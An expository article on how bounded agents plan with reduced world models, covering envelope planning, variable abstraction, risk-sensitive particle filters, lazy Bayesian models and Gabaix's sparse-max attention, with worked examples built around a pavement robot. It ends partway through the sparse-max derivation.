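# Planning on a reduced set of world states: how bounded agents choose what to ignore, and the errors that follow

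## What does it mean to plan with only part of the world in view?

Planning means choosing actions in advance, using a model of how the world responds to them. For most large problems, the model contains far more situations than the planner has time or memory to examine. People, firms, robots and computer programs therefore plan on a reduced set: they keep the situations that seem to matter, drop the rest, and choose as though the dropped ones could not arise. Researchers in automated planning, economics, decision theory and psychology have studied this reduction, usually under different names. It saves a lot of work, but sometimes leads to a bad choice that planning with the full set would have prevented.

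### States, actions and policies

A *state* describes everything about the world that matters to the problem. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011), a survey of planning under uncertainty, adds the usual requirement that a state hold enough information to predict the next one without knowing the history. In each state the planner, or *agent*, picks an *action*. *Transition probabilities* give the chance that an action taken in a given state leads to each possible next state. Actions have costs, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

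*Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) describes a robot that travels along a pavement beside a street. It slides into the street with probability 0.1 at high speed and 0.02 at low speed. These probabilities come from the paper, but the following costs are invented for illustration. The fast trip costs 10, the slow trip costs 15, and a slide adds a cost L for damage, danger and the time the robot needs to find its way back.

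The *expected cost* of a trip is the average of its possible costs, each weighted by its probability. This is 10 + 0.1 × L for the fast trip and 15 + 0.02 × L for the slow trip. If L is 1,000, the fast trip costs 110 on average and the slow trip 35, so the robot should go slowly.

Longer problems need the same calculation at every step. Pineda and Zilberstein (2017), in *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning*, use a standard form in which the agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. The lowest expected cost from a state s, written V(s), satisfies the equation

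V(s) = min over actions a of [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

where C(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all states s′. At the goal V is zero. The best policy takes, in each state, the action that achieves the minimum. Since each V depends on other Vs, the planner has to solve for all of them together.

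The *full model* contains every state, outcome and probability in the problem. *Regret* is how much worse the chosen action or policy is than the best one, when both are evaluated in the full model. A robot that goes fast when L is 1,000 has a regret of 110 − 35 = 75.

### Why the full model grows too large

Planners usually describe states with variables rather than listing them one by one, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. With n yes-or-no variables there are 2ⁿ states, so ten variables give 1,024 states and thirty give more than a billion. The running example in the survey by Boutilier and colleagues is an office robot that fetches coffee and mail and tidies a laboratory. Its world has five locations, five degrees of tidiness and four yes-or-no facts, such as whether the robot is holding coffee. That makes 400 states, and each further yes-or-no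 fact doubles the number. For the pavement robot, the extra facts might include whether the ground is wet, whether a car is coming and whether the battery is low.

Pineda and Zilberstein write that computing the value of even one fixed policy takes effort at least quadratic in the number of states. With thirty yes-or-no variables, that means more than 10¹⁸ operations. They also cite a 1997 result by Littman, who showed that when a problem is described compactly, as a list of variables and rules, just deciding whether a plan exists is EXPTIME-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, and no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time. That is a worst-case result, and many real problems have regularities that a planner can exploit, but the planner cannot count on them.

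### An agent inside its world

Limited computing power is a practical obstacle to planning with a full model of the world. Someone could in principle write the model down, and a faster machine could handle more of it. Work on agent foundations, which studies what good reasoning would be for an agent that is itself part of the world, identifies an obstacle that faster hardware would not remove. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game from outside and can hold in his mind the whole game and every alternative game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the environment she acts on, so she is smaller than it. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, part of the same work, explains that a fully detailed model of the environment would have to include the agent, and therefore the agent's own model. That self-model alone would be as big as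 the whole agent, leaving no room for the rest of the world.

A Bayesian agent learns by assigning probabilities to a set of hypotheses about the world and updating those probabilities as evidence comes in. Most proofs that this works well assume *realizability*, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses and starts with a nonzero probability. An agent too small to store even one fully accurate hypothesis cannot meet this condition.

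Even when none of its hypotheses is true, a Bayesian agent's total prediction loss exceeds that of any hypothesis it holds by at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's starting probability. If a hypothesis starts at 1 in 1,024, the agent loses at most ten bits more than that hypothesis would, however long it runs. But MIRI lists other problems: the agent's beliefs may oscillate forever, its probabilities may be poorly calibrated, its estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad, and it may misidentify what causes what. A planner needs to get several of these things right. Suppose the pavement robot has only hypotheses in which the ground is always dry. Experience can lead it to the best of these but never to the right one, and it will calculate its expected costs using the slide probabilities from that dry hypothesis.

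The argument has a weakness, which Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge. A small agent might know the true laws of physics and the exact starting conditions, which could be short to write down, yet be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. Whether such an agent "has" the right model depends on the definition, but even if it does, that helps little with planning, because the equation for V requires those consequences.

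Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalise the idea in *The World Is Bigger!*. They treat the world as an unbounded computation, like Conway's Game of Life on an infinite grid, where each cell changes according to its eight neighbours. The agent is a finite part of that computation. They prove that such an agent, whatever its capacity, faces a decision problem with infinitely many states that it can only partly observe. The proof concerns an idealised world and does not show how much worse an agent performs on any particular task because it is small.

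The two kinds of limit also differ in who can measure the loss they cause. On a planning benchmark, a researcher with a large computer can sometimes solve the full model and calculate the regret of a plan that took less computation, but an agent inside its world never has that full solution to compare against.

### Savage's small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage met the same difficulty in the foundations of decision theory. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) defines a state as a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". A world of a dozen eggs, each either good or rotten, has 2¹², or 4,096, states. If only the one brown egg among them matters, two states are enough, and each corresponds to 2,048 states of the larger world. Savage points out that the smaller world neglects distinctions between states but does not ignore any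 state outright. He allows that ignoring states may also be useful when a person regards them as virtually impossible.

The extreme case is what Savage called the grand world, in which a person makes a single decision, how to live, with every possible course of events in view. Savage thought the maxim "look before you leap" absurd if it required this. Nobody can plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. People instead plan in small worlds, limited enough that they can look before they leap, though Savage admitted that he had no general criteria for choosing them. *Making decisions in large worlds* interprets Savage strictly, as holding that Bayesian decision theory is valid only in a small world, and seeks a different account of rational choice in a large one.

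Savage imagines a man named Jones who must choose between a sedan, a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. In the small world these are three definite prizes, but a consequence treated as certain there is really another gamble. The convertible's worth in the grand world depends on whether Jones gets his long holiday somewhere warm, and the value of the cash depends on illness and inflation.

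This can distort probabilities without any visible inconsistency. Let g and h be two such consequences, with h the better, and let P be a person's real probabilities. Savage showed that if the small world satisfies his axioms of rational preference, the probability that the person's small-world choices imply for an event B is

Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g)

where E(h − g) is the average advantage of h over g, and E(h − g | B) is that advantage if B happens. An illustrative case shows the effect. Say Jones gives the warm holiday a probability of 0.5, and the convertible is worth 3 units more to him than the sedan if the holiday comes off and 1 unit more if it does not. Then Q is 0.5 × 3 / 2 = 0.75. Offered bets in which a car is the prize, Jones behaves like a man who thinks the holiday three times as likely to happen as not.

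Savage called a small world with this defect a pseudo-microcosm, and a sound one a microcosm. A small world is sound when B has no bearing on what the prizes are worth, as with the numbers in a lottery drum. He thought people were unlikely to mistake a pseudo-microcosm for a microcosm, but he could not find a way to tell them apart without reasoning about the grand world.

### How planners cut a model down

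A planner creates a *truncated model* by removing some states, variables or outcomes of actions before planning begins. The states it removes are *dropped states*, and the rest are *kept states*. Different methods of removal lose different information.

A planner can drop states outright. The planner in *Planning Under Time Constraints in Stochastic Domains* (Dean, Kaelbling and colleagues, 1993) works on an "envelope" of states that the agent is likely to meet on the way to its goal, and enlarges the envelope as time allows. If the pavement robot's planner drops the state "in the street", it no longer accounts for the slide at either speed.

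Dropping a variable is a different operation, which Boutilier and colleagues class as abstraction. If the robot's model leaves out whether the ground is wet, each wet state merges with the otherwise identical dry state, and the number of states halves. The 0.1 can still be right as an average over wet and dry days, but the robot can no longer choose to slow down only when the ground is wet.

Merging states, or aggregation, lets the planner group any states together, such as all positions along a stretch of pavement. Dropping a variable is a special case, and so is Savage's brown egg. If the merged states have the same value, merging them loses no information about value. Boutilier and colleagues describe a problem with 1.7 million states whose values fit exactly into a decision tree with 40,000 end points. Their tree-based method solved it in less than half the time a standard algorithm took.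 On problems built so that every state had a different value, the method ran about 100 times slower than the standard one because it had to build the tree on top of doing all the usual work.

Finally, a planner can keep a state and drop some of the *outcomes* that lead to it. Pineda and Zilberstein divide the outcomes of each action into primary ones, which the plan always takes into account, and exceptions, which it takes into account only up to a set number of occurrences. The simplest version keeps only the most likely outcome of each action and allows no exceptions, so the planner treats the world as deterministic. If a dropped outcome then happens, the agent has no instruction for the state it is in and must make a new plan from there, which is called *replanning*. Replanning works only if the goal can still be reached. A planner that considers only the most likely outcomes can miss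 a *dead end*, a state from which the goal can't be reached. Replanning may also come at a bad time. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein are concerned that their robot would be standing in traffic while it replans, so they propose a portfolio of coarse and detailed models.

### Where the dropped probability goes

Merging states preserves the total probability, because each group has the combined probability of its members, but dropping states reduces it. If the robot's fast trip has a 0.1 chance of a slide and the planner deletes the slide, the probabilities of the remaining outcomes add up to only 0.9. A *sparse projection* replaces a probability distribution over many states with one over a few kept states, so it has to reassign the missing 0.1 to those states.

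The usual answer is to rescale the kept probabilities by dividing each by their total. Suppose the fast trip ends on time with probability 0.6, late with probability 0.3 and in the street with probability 0.1. With the slide into the street removed, the probability of arriving on time becomes 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67, and that of arriving late about 0.33. The relative probabilities of the kept outcomes are unchanged, but the robot now plans as if it were certain to stay on the pavement. Both papers on reduced models mention rescaling as the simple choice and allow for others.

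Dean and colleagues send the missing probability to a *catch-all state*, a single extra state that stands for everything outside the kept ones. They name it OUT. For an action a in a kept state s, the probability of entering it is

Pr(s, a, OUT) = 1 − Σ Pr(s, a, s′)

with the sum taken over the kept states s′. The planner then has to put a price on OUT. Their suggestion is the estimated value of the state in which the agent would find itself, less an allowance for the time it would spend making a new plan.

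If the catch-all state carries an extra penalty c, the pavement robot compares 10 + 0.1 × c for going fast with 15 + 0.02 × c for going slowly. The two are equal when c is 62.5. If the true penalty for a slide is 1,000, any estimate above 62.5 correctly leads the robot to go slowly, even if the estimate is far from 1,000. An estimate of 50 leads it to go fast, at a regret of 75. Rescaling has the same effect here as setting c to zero. Planning with a catch-all state therefore requires much less knowledge than planning with the full model, though the planner must still know how much probability it has dropped and roughly how bad the dropped states are.

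### The robot with a cutoff

Most planners that leave out states, variables or outcomes need a rule for choosing which ones to drop. A *relevance threshold* is a level below which the planner drops them. It may be a *probability cutoff*, which depends only on how likely a state is, or an *impact threshold*, which applies to the state's probability multiplied by what is at stake in it.

Suppose a slide costs 1,000, and the robot ignores outcomes with a probability below 0.15 and rescales the remaining probabilities. Sliding falls below this cutoff on both the fast and the slow trip, so the truncated model leaves it out. The model estimates a cost of 10 for the fast trip and 15 for the slow one, so the robot goes fast. The true expected cost is 110 for the fast trip and 35 for the slow one.

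If the cutoff is lowered to 0.05, the model keeps the fast slide, which has a probability of 0.1, and drops only the slow slide. The robot compares 110 with 15 and correctly goes slowly. Its estimate for the slow trip is still badly wrong, because the correct figure is 35. A budget or insurance price based on 15 would be much too low, but the error is too small to change which speed the robot chooses.

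That depends on how much a slide costs. If it costs 55, the true expected costs are 15.5 for the fast trip and 16.1 for the slow one, so going fast is now slightly better. With the cutoff of 0.05, the robot compares 15.5 with 15 and goes slowly, at a regret of 0.6. With the coarse cutoff of 0.15, which did so much harm before, the robot compares 10 with 15 and correctly goes fast.

| Cost of a slide | Cutoff | Fast trip in the model | Slow trip in the model | Choice | True cost of the choice | Regret |
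|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | none | 110 | 35 | slow | 35 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 10 | 15 | fast | 110 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 110 | 15 | slow | 35 | 0 |
| 55 | none | 15.5 | 16.1 | fast | 15.5 | 0 |
| 55 | 0.15 | 10 | 15 | fast | 15.5 | 0 |
| 55 | 0.05 | 15.5 | 15 | slow | 16.1 | 0.6 |

So keeping more of the world in a model does not always lead to a better choice. But the possible regret differs greatly between the two cutoffs. With the cutoff of 0.05, the robot errs only when a slide costs between 50 and 62.5, and its regret never exceeds 1 in this example. With the cutoff of 0.15, it errs whenever a slide costs more than 62.5, and its regret, 0.08 × L − 5, grows without limit as the cost of a slide, L, rises.

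## How does an agent choose which states to keep?

The pavement robot could apply its cutoff easily because it had only a few outcomes to consider and knew how likely and how bad each one was. A planner with a billion states can't inspect them all, since that would take much of the work it is trying to save, so it needs a way to find the states worth keeping without examining the rest. One procedure keeps the states that the agent will probably visit on its way to the goal, and another keeps the variables with the most effect on reward. A method for robots with unreliable sensors weights each state's probability by how bad it would be to overlook that state. In a looser proposal, from work on agent foundations, the agent selects nothing in advance and works out only the parts of its model that a particular decision requires.

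### Keep what the agent will probably reach

In *Planning With Deadlines in Stochastic Domains*, Dean, Kaelbling and colleagues (1993) tested the envelope method on a simulated robot crossing one floor of an office building. The floor had 166 locations and the robot could face four ways, which made 664 states. The robot could stay put, go forward, turn left, turn right or turn around. Staying put always worked. In most places the other actions worked with probability 0.8, and otherwise the robot might overshoot, turn too far or slip sideways. It received a reward of −1 per step until it reached its goal, so the value of a state was roughly minus the expected number of steps from there to the goal.

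The planner builds its truncated model in rounds:

1. It searches for a path from the start to the goal, trying the most probable outcome of each action first. The states on this path are the first envelope.
2. It adds the catch-all state OUT, which receives whatever probability leads out of the envelope. OUT is *absorbing*: every action taken there leads back to OUT. The planner gives it a fixed value, which acts as the price of leaving the envelope.
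3. It finds the best policy for this small model by *policy iteration*, a standard algorithm that evaluates a policy, switches to a better action wherever one exists, and repeats until no switch helps.
4. It identifies the *fringe*, the states outside the envelope that the agent could enter in one step while following the new policy. By simulating the policy it estimates how likely the agent is to fall out into each of them, and it adds the likeliest ones to the envelope.
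5. It solves the enlarged model, starting from the old policy, and goes back to step 4 until time runs out or the envelope contains every state.

Outside the envelope, the agent takes default actions, or *reflexes*. *Deliberation Scheduling for Time-Critical Sequential Decision Making* (Dean, Kaelbling and colleagues, 2013), a companion paper written in 1993 and posted online later, gives a five-state example. The agent starts in state 1, the goal is state 4, and action *a* leads from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 4. The envelope is therefore {1, 2, 4}. The policy prescribes *a* in these three states and a reflex, *b*, in the other two, so the agent always has an action to take, even if nobody has checked that *b* is sensible.

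Solving the enlarged model usually takes only two or three iterations, because a few extra states rarely change the policy much. The exceptions matter more, such as a stairwell on the office floor that the robot could fall into from the north side and never leave. While the stairwell was outside the envelope, the robot took the shortest path past it. Once the planner added the stairwell, the robot went around it to the north. After the planner added all the surrounding states, the robot took a longer, safer route behind the barriers on the other sides.

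The settings of that run explain the change. Dean and colleagues gave OUT a value of −4,000 and discounted rewards by a factor of 0.999999 per step. A robot stuck in the stairwell receives a reward of −1 at every step forever, which adds up to −1 / (1 − 0.999999), or −1,000,000. While the stairwell was part of OUT, the model gave falling into it the same penalty as slipping into a harmless stretch of corridor that was also in OUT, which was only 1/250 of the true penalty.

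The planner adds states in order of probability, so a rare hazard enters the envelope late. Until then, the penalty for entering OUT is the robot's only protection against it. Setting that penalty well requires some idea of what lies outside the envelope. In later experiments, in which the robot moved while it planned, Dean and colleagues changed the model so that the robot always had some chance of getting back into the envelope. This chance determined how strongly the robot avoided falling out. They found the proper value hard to determine in theory, but easily found a workable one by trial.

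The planner must also decide how many fringe states to add in each round. A large batch improves the policy more but takes longer to solve. In the 1993 test, Dean and colleagues collected 1.6 million data points on the same floor and used them to choose the batch with the highest expected improvement per unit of computing time. In results averaged over 620 runs, the planner had a good policy early and typically came close to the best one sooner than ordinary policy iteration on all 664 states. Simpler schemes, such as adding the whole fringe each time, did fairly well but not as well.

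None of this guarantees that a larger envelope gives a better policy. The best that Dean and colleagues hoped for was improvement in expectation, averaged over starting points and goals, and they noted that one can construct environments in which even that is impossible. They expected it in "moderately benign" ones. Dean and colleagues later listed three properties that the environment should have:

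- *High solution density*: plausible routes to the goal are easy to find, even if they are not the best ones.
- *Low dispersion*: each state leads directly to only a few others. On the office floor the average was 15.6.
- *Continuity*: states a few steps apart have similar values, so the planner can estimate the value of one from its neighbours.

The stairwell violates the last of these, since one step separates an ordinary piece of corridor from a state worth −1,000,000. The method's estimate of what lies outside the envelope is therefore least reliable around hazards, where accuracy matters most. The method also helps little when only one path leads to the goal, because the initial search already finds it, or when the agent cannot recover from the states the method adds to the envelope.

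A robot that plans as it moves has to remove states too, or its model keeps growing. Removing the states it is unlikely to reach is risky, because a state may be unlikely only because the policy steers around it. If the planner deletes a stairwell on those grounds, the model no longer contains the reason for the detour. Dean and colleagues wanted to remove only places the robot had already passed, so they pruned the least likely states among those with a lower value than the current one. Taken literally, this rule could still prune a stairwell ahead, because hardly any state has a lower value than a stairwell. Their tests of pruning didn't expose the problem in its worst form, because they had removed inescapable states, such as stairwells, from the building.

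In those tests the envelope method did no better than policy iteration in small buildings, but it had a clear advantage in larger ones, which were made by joining copies of the same floor. If the first path was poor, the planner ended up exploring most of the building and lost its advantage in speed.

### Keep the variables that affect the reward

An envelope leaves most states out of the calculation. Dearden and Boutilier objected to this in *Abstraction and Approximate Decision Theoretic Planning*. They also objected to the penalty assigned to OUT, because they did not see how to set it for a desired level of accuracy. Their own method drops variables and merges the states that differ only in those variables, so every state of the full model has at least a little influence on the policy.

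In one example, a robot fetches coffee from a shop across the street. Six yes-or-no facts describe its world, giving 64 states: whether the robot is in the office, whether it has coffee, whether the user has coffee, whether it is raining, whether the robot has an umbrella and whether the robot is wet. The robot gets a reward of 0.8 for each step in which the user has coffee and 0.2 for each step in which the robot is dry.

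The planner starts with the variables that appear in the reward. It fixes each one in turn and checks how much the reward can still vary. Fixing whether the user has coffee leaves a variation of only 0.2, while fixing whether the robot is wet leaves 0.8, so the planner keeps the coffee variable first.

Next, the planner works backwards through the actions. Delivery changes whether the user has coffee, and its result depends on whether the robot is in the office and holding coffee, so the planner keeps those two variables too. Buying coffee and moving depend only on the robot's location, so they add no new variables. The planner drops the rain, the umbrella and the wetness, leaving eight states. This search is quick because it goes through the actions and variables, never the states.

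The planner has kept everything that influences a kept variable, so all full states inside a merged state have the same chance of moving to any other merged state. The small model's transition probabilities are therefore exact, and only its rewards are approximate. Each merged state gets the midpoint of the rewards inside it, which is 0.9 if the user has coffee and 0.1 if not.

Solving the small model took 2 per cent as long as solving the full one. Dearden and Boutilier report that the resulting policy chose a best action in all but one of the 64 states. In the exception, the robot is in the office, it is raining, and the robot should pick up the umbrella before it leaves. They admit that luck played a part. After delivering the coffee, the robot had nothing left to gain in its small model, and it happened to settle on a harmless action. If it had settled on walking back and forth across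 the street, it would have got wet whenever it rained.

They also proved a limit on the loss. Let δ be the largest difference between two rewards inside the same merged state, and β the discount factor. Then, from any starting state,

loss ≤ β × δ / (1 − β)

The midpoint differs from the true reward by at most δ/2 in each step. At worst, the planner overrates its chosen policy by δ/2 and underrates the best policy by δ/2, so it can lose up to δ per step. The first step adds no loss, because both policies start in the same state and collect the same reward there. Adding up the discounted losses from the remaining steps gives the formula. In the coffee problem, δ is 0.2 and β is 0.95, so the loss is at most 3.8, while the values of the states under the best policy range from about 12 to 20.

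A larger version of the problem had 2,048 states, with values between 22.4 and 42.0 under the best policy. Solving it in full took 1,588 seconds. Dearden and Boutilier compared this with the three abstractions that their method could produce:

| Abstract states | Seconds to solve | Full states with a suboptimal action | Average loss | Largest loss | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.34 | 42.9% | 8.26 | 19.6 | 20.9 |
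| 64 | 1.03 | 20.8% | 3.27 | 7.39 | 7.6 |
| 256 | 9.74 | 6.6% | 0.22 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The largest losses come close to the guaranteed limits, so the formula is not overcautious in this problem. The 256-state model is a very good trade-off, with an average loss of 0.22 for less than 1 per cent of the computing time. The method did less well in another test, in which an agent had to shape, clean, paint and join two objects. It gave only one abstraction, which reduced 512 states to 32, and the policy lost 5.99 on average when the best values ranged from 0 to 20.

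Having so few sizes to choose from is a limitation. If the designer of the small coffee robot decides that getting wet matters, the backward search also adds the rain and the umbrella, and the model grows from eight states back to 64. Any variable that influences a kept one, even slightly, must also be kept. Dearden and Boutilier also tried a looser version that ignores weak influences, but they had trouble constructing abstractions with tight, predictable limits on the loss.

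The guarantee also limits only the absolute loss, so the agent could still lose a large share of the available value. If the shop had no coffee, for example, staying dry would be the best the robot could do, but its model doesn't represent whether it is dry.

When the planner ranks the variables in the reward, it considers only how much is at stake and ignores probability. If a slide carried a penalty of 1,000, the pavement robot's planner would first keep the variable for whether the robot is in the street, even if slides happened once in a billion trips. An envelope planner has the opposite weakness. Dearden and Boutilier regard the two approaches as complementary. An agent can use the abstract policy for its default reactions and, when it has time, search ahead from its current state in full detail, using the abstract model to value the states at the edge of the search.

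### Keep what is likely or costly

Both of these planners assume that the agent knows which state it is in. Many robots have to infer their state from noisy sensors, and memory also limits how many possibilities they can track. A *particle filter* represents the robot's beliefs with a limited number of samples, or particles, each a complete guess at the current state. The share of particles in a state represents that state's probability. When the robot acts, the filter updates every particle by simulating the action. When a sensor reading arrives, the filter weights each particle by how probable that reading would be if the guess were right. It then draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, so guesses that fit the reading well tend to be duplicated and those that fit poorly tend to disappear.

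This amounts to a sparse projection at every step, and the particles determine which states the robot keeps. *Real-time Fault Detection and Situational Awareness for Rovers* (Dearden, Willeke et al., 2004) describes how a state may have a real chance of being the true one and yet contain no particle, in which case the filter treats it as impossible. Fault states are the most likely to end up empty because faults are rare, even though the filter's purpose is to detect them. Suppose a fault has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the filter has 1,000 particles. The fault state will contain a tenth of a particle on average, so it will usually contain none. A plain particle filter therefore has an unchosen probability cutoff of roughly one divided by the number of particles.

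Thrun, Langford and Verma, in *Risk Sensitive Particle Filters*, draw particles from a different distribution. A plain filter draws them in proportion to p(s), the probability of state s given all the data so far. Theirs draws them in proportion to

r(s) × p(s)

where r(s) is the risk of failing to keep track of s. This takes only two changes to the algorithm. The filter includes the risk when it draws the first particles, and afterwards it multiplies the weight of each particle by r(new state) / r(old state). Dividing by the old risk prevents the filter from counting the same risk again at every step.

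If the fault in the illustration above has a risk 1,000 times that of normal running, the fault has a weight of 0.1 and normal running has a weight of 0.9999, so about 91 of the 1,000 particles go to the fault. The cutoff is now an impact threshold, but the particle counts no longer represent probabilities. A planner that read them as probabilities would put the chance of a fault at 9 per cent. To recover the true probability, it has to divide each particle's weight by its risk.

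To compute the risk, Thrun and colleagues add a yes-or-no variable to the state that records whether the filter is tracking the robot well or badly. If it is tracking well, they assume the robot chooses the action with the lowest cost. If it is tracking badly, they assume a mixture of random actions and the worst possible one. The filter occasionally switches between the two conditions. The risk r(s) is the difference between the expected future costs from state s under the two conditions, so it measures how much it helps to know that the robot is in s. A state where disaster follows whatever the robot does has a low risk in this sense, because knowing about it would not help. They describe their derivation of this formula as a sequence of rough approximations.

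The first test used a robot called Pearl in an assisted living facility. Pearl had to stay out of parts of a crowded dining room because it might hurt people there and its sensors could detect obstacles at only one height. The experimenters "kidnapped" the robot, making its position estimate wrong as if someone had carried it elsewhere, and counted the sensor readings it needed to recover. They used real data from dinner time and repeated every experiment 20 times.

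| Measure | Plain filter | Risk-sensitive filter |
|---|---|---|
| Readings to recover at location A | 120 | 89.3 |
| Readings to recover at location B | 301 | 203 |
| Readings to recover at location C | 63.2 | 53.2 |
| Safety violations after kidnapping | 96.1 | 57.4 |

Violations fell by 40 per cent with almost no extra computation. The improvement is least clear at C, where it is 10 readings and the reported variation is 6.2 for the plain filter and 7.7 for the new one. All three locations were in high-risk areas, where the new filter places extra particles. It must place fewer elsewhere, and the test does not show how much longer Pearl would take to recover in a harmless corridor.

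In the second test, a rover's wheel jammed against a rock at the 17th time step and came free when the rover reversed. At the 30th step, a gear on another wheel broke permanently. With 1,000 particles or more, the risk-sensitive filter identified both faults with almost no error, while the plain filter still made errors with 100,000. According to Dearden and colleagues, who report the experiment in more detail, the plain filter with smaller samples always estimated that the rover was running normally. Occasionally a particle jumped to a fault state, but it was the wrong fault and the particle was eliminated immediately.

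Thrun and colleagues caution that this test used simulated data and a loss function they had tuned by hand. So it shows that a filter can find rare faults with few particles if someone has specified which states are dangerous. It doesn't show whether their risk calculation would have identified those states without that help. The evidence for that calculation comes from Pearl.

Dearden and colleagues also tried merging states within a particle filter. On a six-wheeled rover, a fault in any of the three wheels on one side has similar effects, so a single particle can represent a fault somewhere on that side. When enough particles collect in the merged state, the filter splits it into a separate state for each wheel. With small samples, this method tracked the rover's state more accurately than a plain particle filter. It doesn't need a measure of how bad each error would be, but the designer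 has to group the faults beforehand.

### Build only what a question touches

*How We Picture Bayesian Agents*, an essay by John Wentworth and David Lorell, describes an agent that never lists the possible states. In the usual picture, a Bayesian agent updates the probability of every possible state after each observation and averages over all of them to evaluate each action. Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent can behave this way without carrying out any of those steps in full.

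An agent can store its model as a causal diagram, in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend only on its direct causes. If each variable has few direct causes, storage grows in proportion to the number of variables. For example, thirty yes-or-no variables with at most two direct causes each need no more than 120 numbers, although together the variables describe over a billion states.

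Pieces of the diagram can also refer to one another, like functions in a computer program. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a model that computes factorials. To find the factorial of 4, it refers to a copy of itself for 3, and so on down to 0, where the answer no longer depends on another copy. A few lines of code can therefore describe an endless diagram, but the agent builds only five copies to get this answer. Programmers call this *lazy evaluation*, which means computing something only when a result depends on it. A lazily evaluated model could include a reference to the agent that holds it, as long as the agent never tries to expand that reference completely. This weakens the objection that an agent has no room for a model of itself, though it helps only where the world has enough repeated structure for a short description.

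When an agent observes something, it revises the variables directly connected to the observation, then their neighbours, and stops where the changes become negligible. Seeing a bird fly past an office window gives a worker no information about the price of petrol, so the revision stops before it reaches the worker's beliefs about petrol. Hidden variables reduce the number of connections the agent needs. An agent that explains bark, leaves and roots by the single idea of a tree can revise its beliefs about each feature through that one variable, without connecting every feature to every other.

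Choosing an action works the same way, because the agent only needs the *difference* in value between its options. Someone deciding between two dishes for lunch can leave out everything that will be the same after either. For the pavement robot the difference between the fast and the slow trip is

(10 + 0.1 × L) − (15 + 0.02 × L) = 0.08 × L − 5

An agent choosing between two trips can ignore next week's weather and the cost of the return journey without any regret, provided that they are the same for both trips. A lazy agent ideally drops only what is the same for every option, whereas an envelope planner and a particle filter drop states that affect the choice and accept some error.

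It is unclear whether real agents can get close to this ideal. Wentworth and Lorell describe the idea but don't test it experimentally. They say nobody yet knows exactly how the message passing should work in large, complex models. They expect differences to usually fade quickly as they spread, but they don't prove this. A choice of career changes far more of the model than a choice of lunch. When an effect is tiny but not zero, the agent has to decide when to stop following it, so it still needs a relevance threshold.

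To save more time, the agent may store and reuse the values of intermediate steps. In the discussion below the essay, Wentworth adds that the agent computes most of these stored values from other stored values. They can become inconsistent with one another, and the agent may have to think for some time to reconcile them.

### What each rule must know in advance

All these methods save work by relying on prior knowledge, but they rely on different kinds of it.

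| What the agent keeps | What it drops | What it must already know |
|---|---|---|
| States along and near a likely path | All other states, which it replaces with OUT | The start, the goal, the probabilities of moving between states and a price for OUT |
| Variables with a large effect on reward, and whatever influences them | The remaining variables | How the reward and every action depend on each variable |
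| States that are likely or costly to overlook | States that receive no particle | How the robot moves, how its sensors err and how risky each state is |
| Parts of the model that affect the current question | Everything that makes no difference to the answer | Which variables influence which |

The envelope planner can ignore most of the building, but it must assign a single value to everything it leaves out. Abstraction doesn't need that value, but it does need someone to describe the problem in terms of variables. It works backwards through those variables, so it can't be used when the planner has only a bare table of states and transitions.

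The risk-sensitive filter is the most demanding method because Thrun and colleagues must solve a planning problem over the entire state space to obtain the risk of every state, and the extra tracking variable doubles the number of states. They can do this before the robot sets out, so the method reduces the work during the journey but still requires a full model. On the rover, people supplied the risk themselves.

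A lazy agent needs a causal diagram with the right connections. If the robot's diagram has no link between its speed and its chance of sliding, the robot won't consider the street when it compares the two trips, however large L is.

Each method also has a setting that controls how much it drops: the number of fringe states per round, how much variation in reward to tolerate, the number of particles, or the largest difference to treat as zero. Dean and colleagues chose theirs using measured improvement per unit of computing time, which they could do only because they had already run the planner many times on the same floor.

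## Where should the threshold of relevance lie?

The relevance thresholds in the planners described so far come from trial and error or a designer's judgement. Another basis, from economics, is to ignore something when the effort of attending to it outweighs the benefit. *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality* (Gabaix, 2014) expresses this idea as a formula called the *sparse max*.

His agent drops variables rather than states. An agent that drops the interest rate acts as though the rate always had its usual value. It doesn't rule out any particular rate, but it treats a year of very high rates exactly like an ordinary year.

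### A price on attention

Suppose someone has to decide how much to spend this month. In principle, the best amount depends on changes in their wealth, national output, the interest rate, demographic trends in China, recent discoveries of copper and thousands of other things. Gabaix measures each variable, x, as a departure from its usual value. In the *default model*, every variable is zero, meaning that nothing unusual has happened, and the agent already knows the best action.

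The agent first gives each variable an attention m between 0 and 1, then picks the best action as though each variable's value were m × x. With m = 1 it sees the variable correctly, and with m = 0 it leaves the variable at its default.

Let b be the amount by which the best action changes when x rises by one. An agent with attention m changes its action by b × m × x when it should change it by b × x, so it misses the best action by (1 − m) × b × x. If utility falls with the square of the miss, and the variables are uncorrelated, each variable causes an expected loss of

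(1/2) × (1 − m)² × V, where V = b² × σ² × c

Here σ² is the variance of x, and c is the curvature of utility, or how sharply utility falls as the action moves away from the best one. This V is the importance of a single variable and is unrelated to V(s), the cost of reaching the goal from a state.

Attention has a cost of k × m. The agent therefore minimises

(1/2) × (1 − m)² × V + k × m

Setting the slope to zero gives (1 − m) × V = k, or m = 1 − k/V. Attention cannot be negative, so the full solution is

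m = max(1 − k/V, 0)

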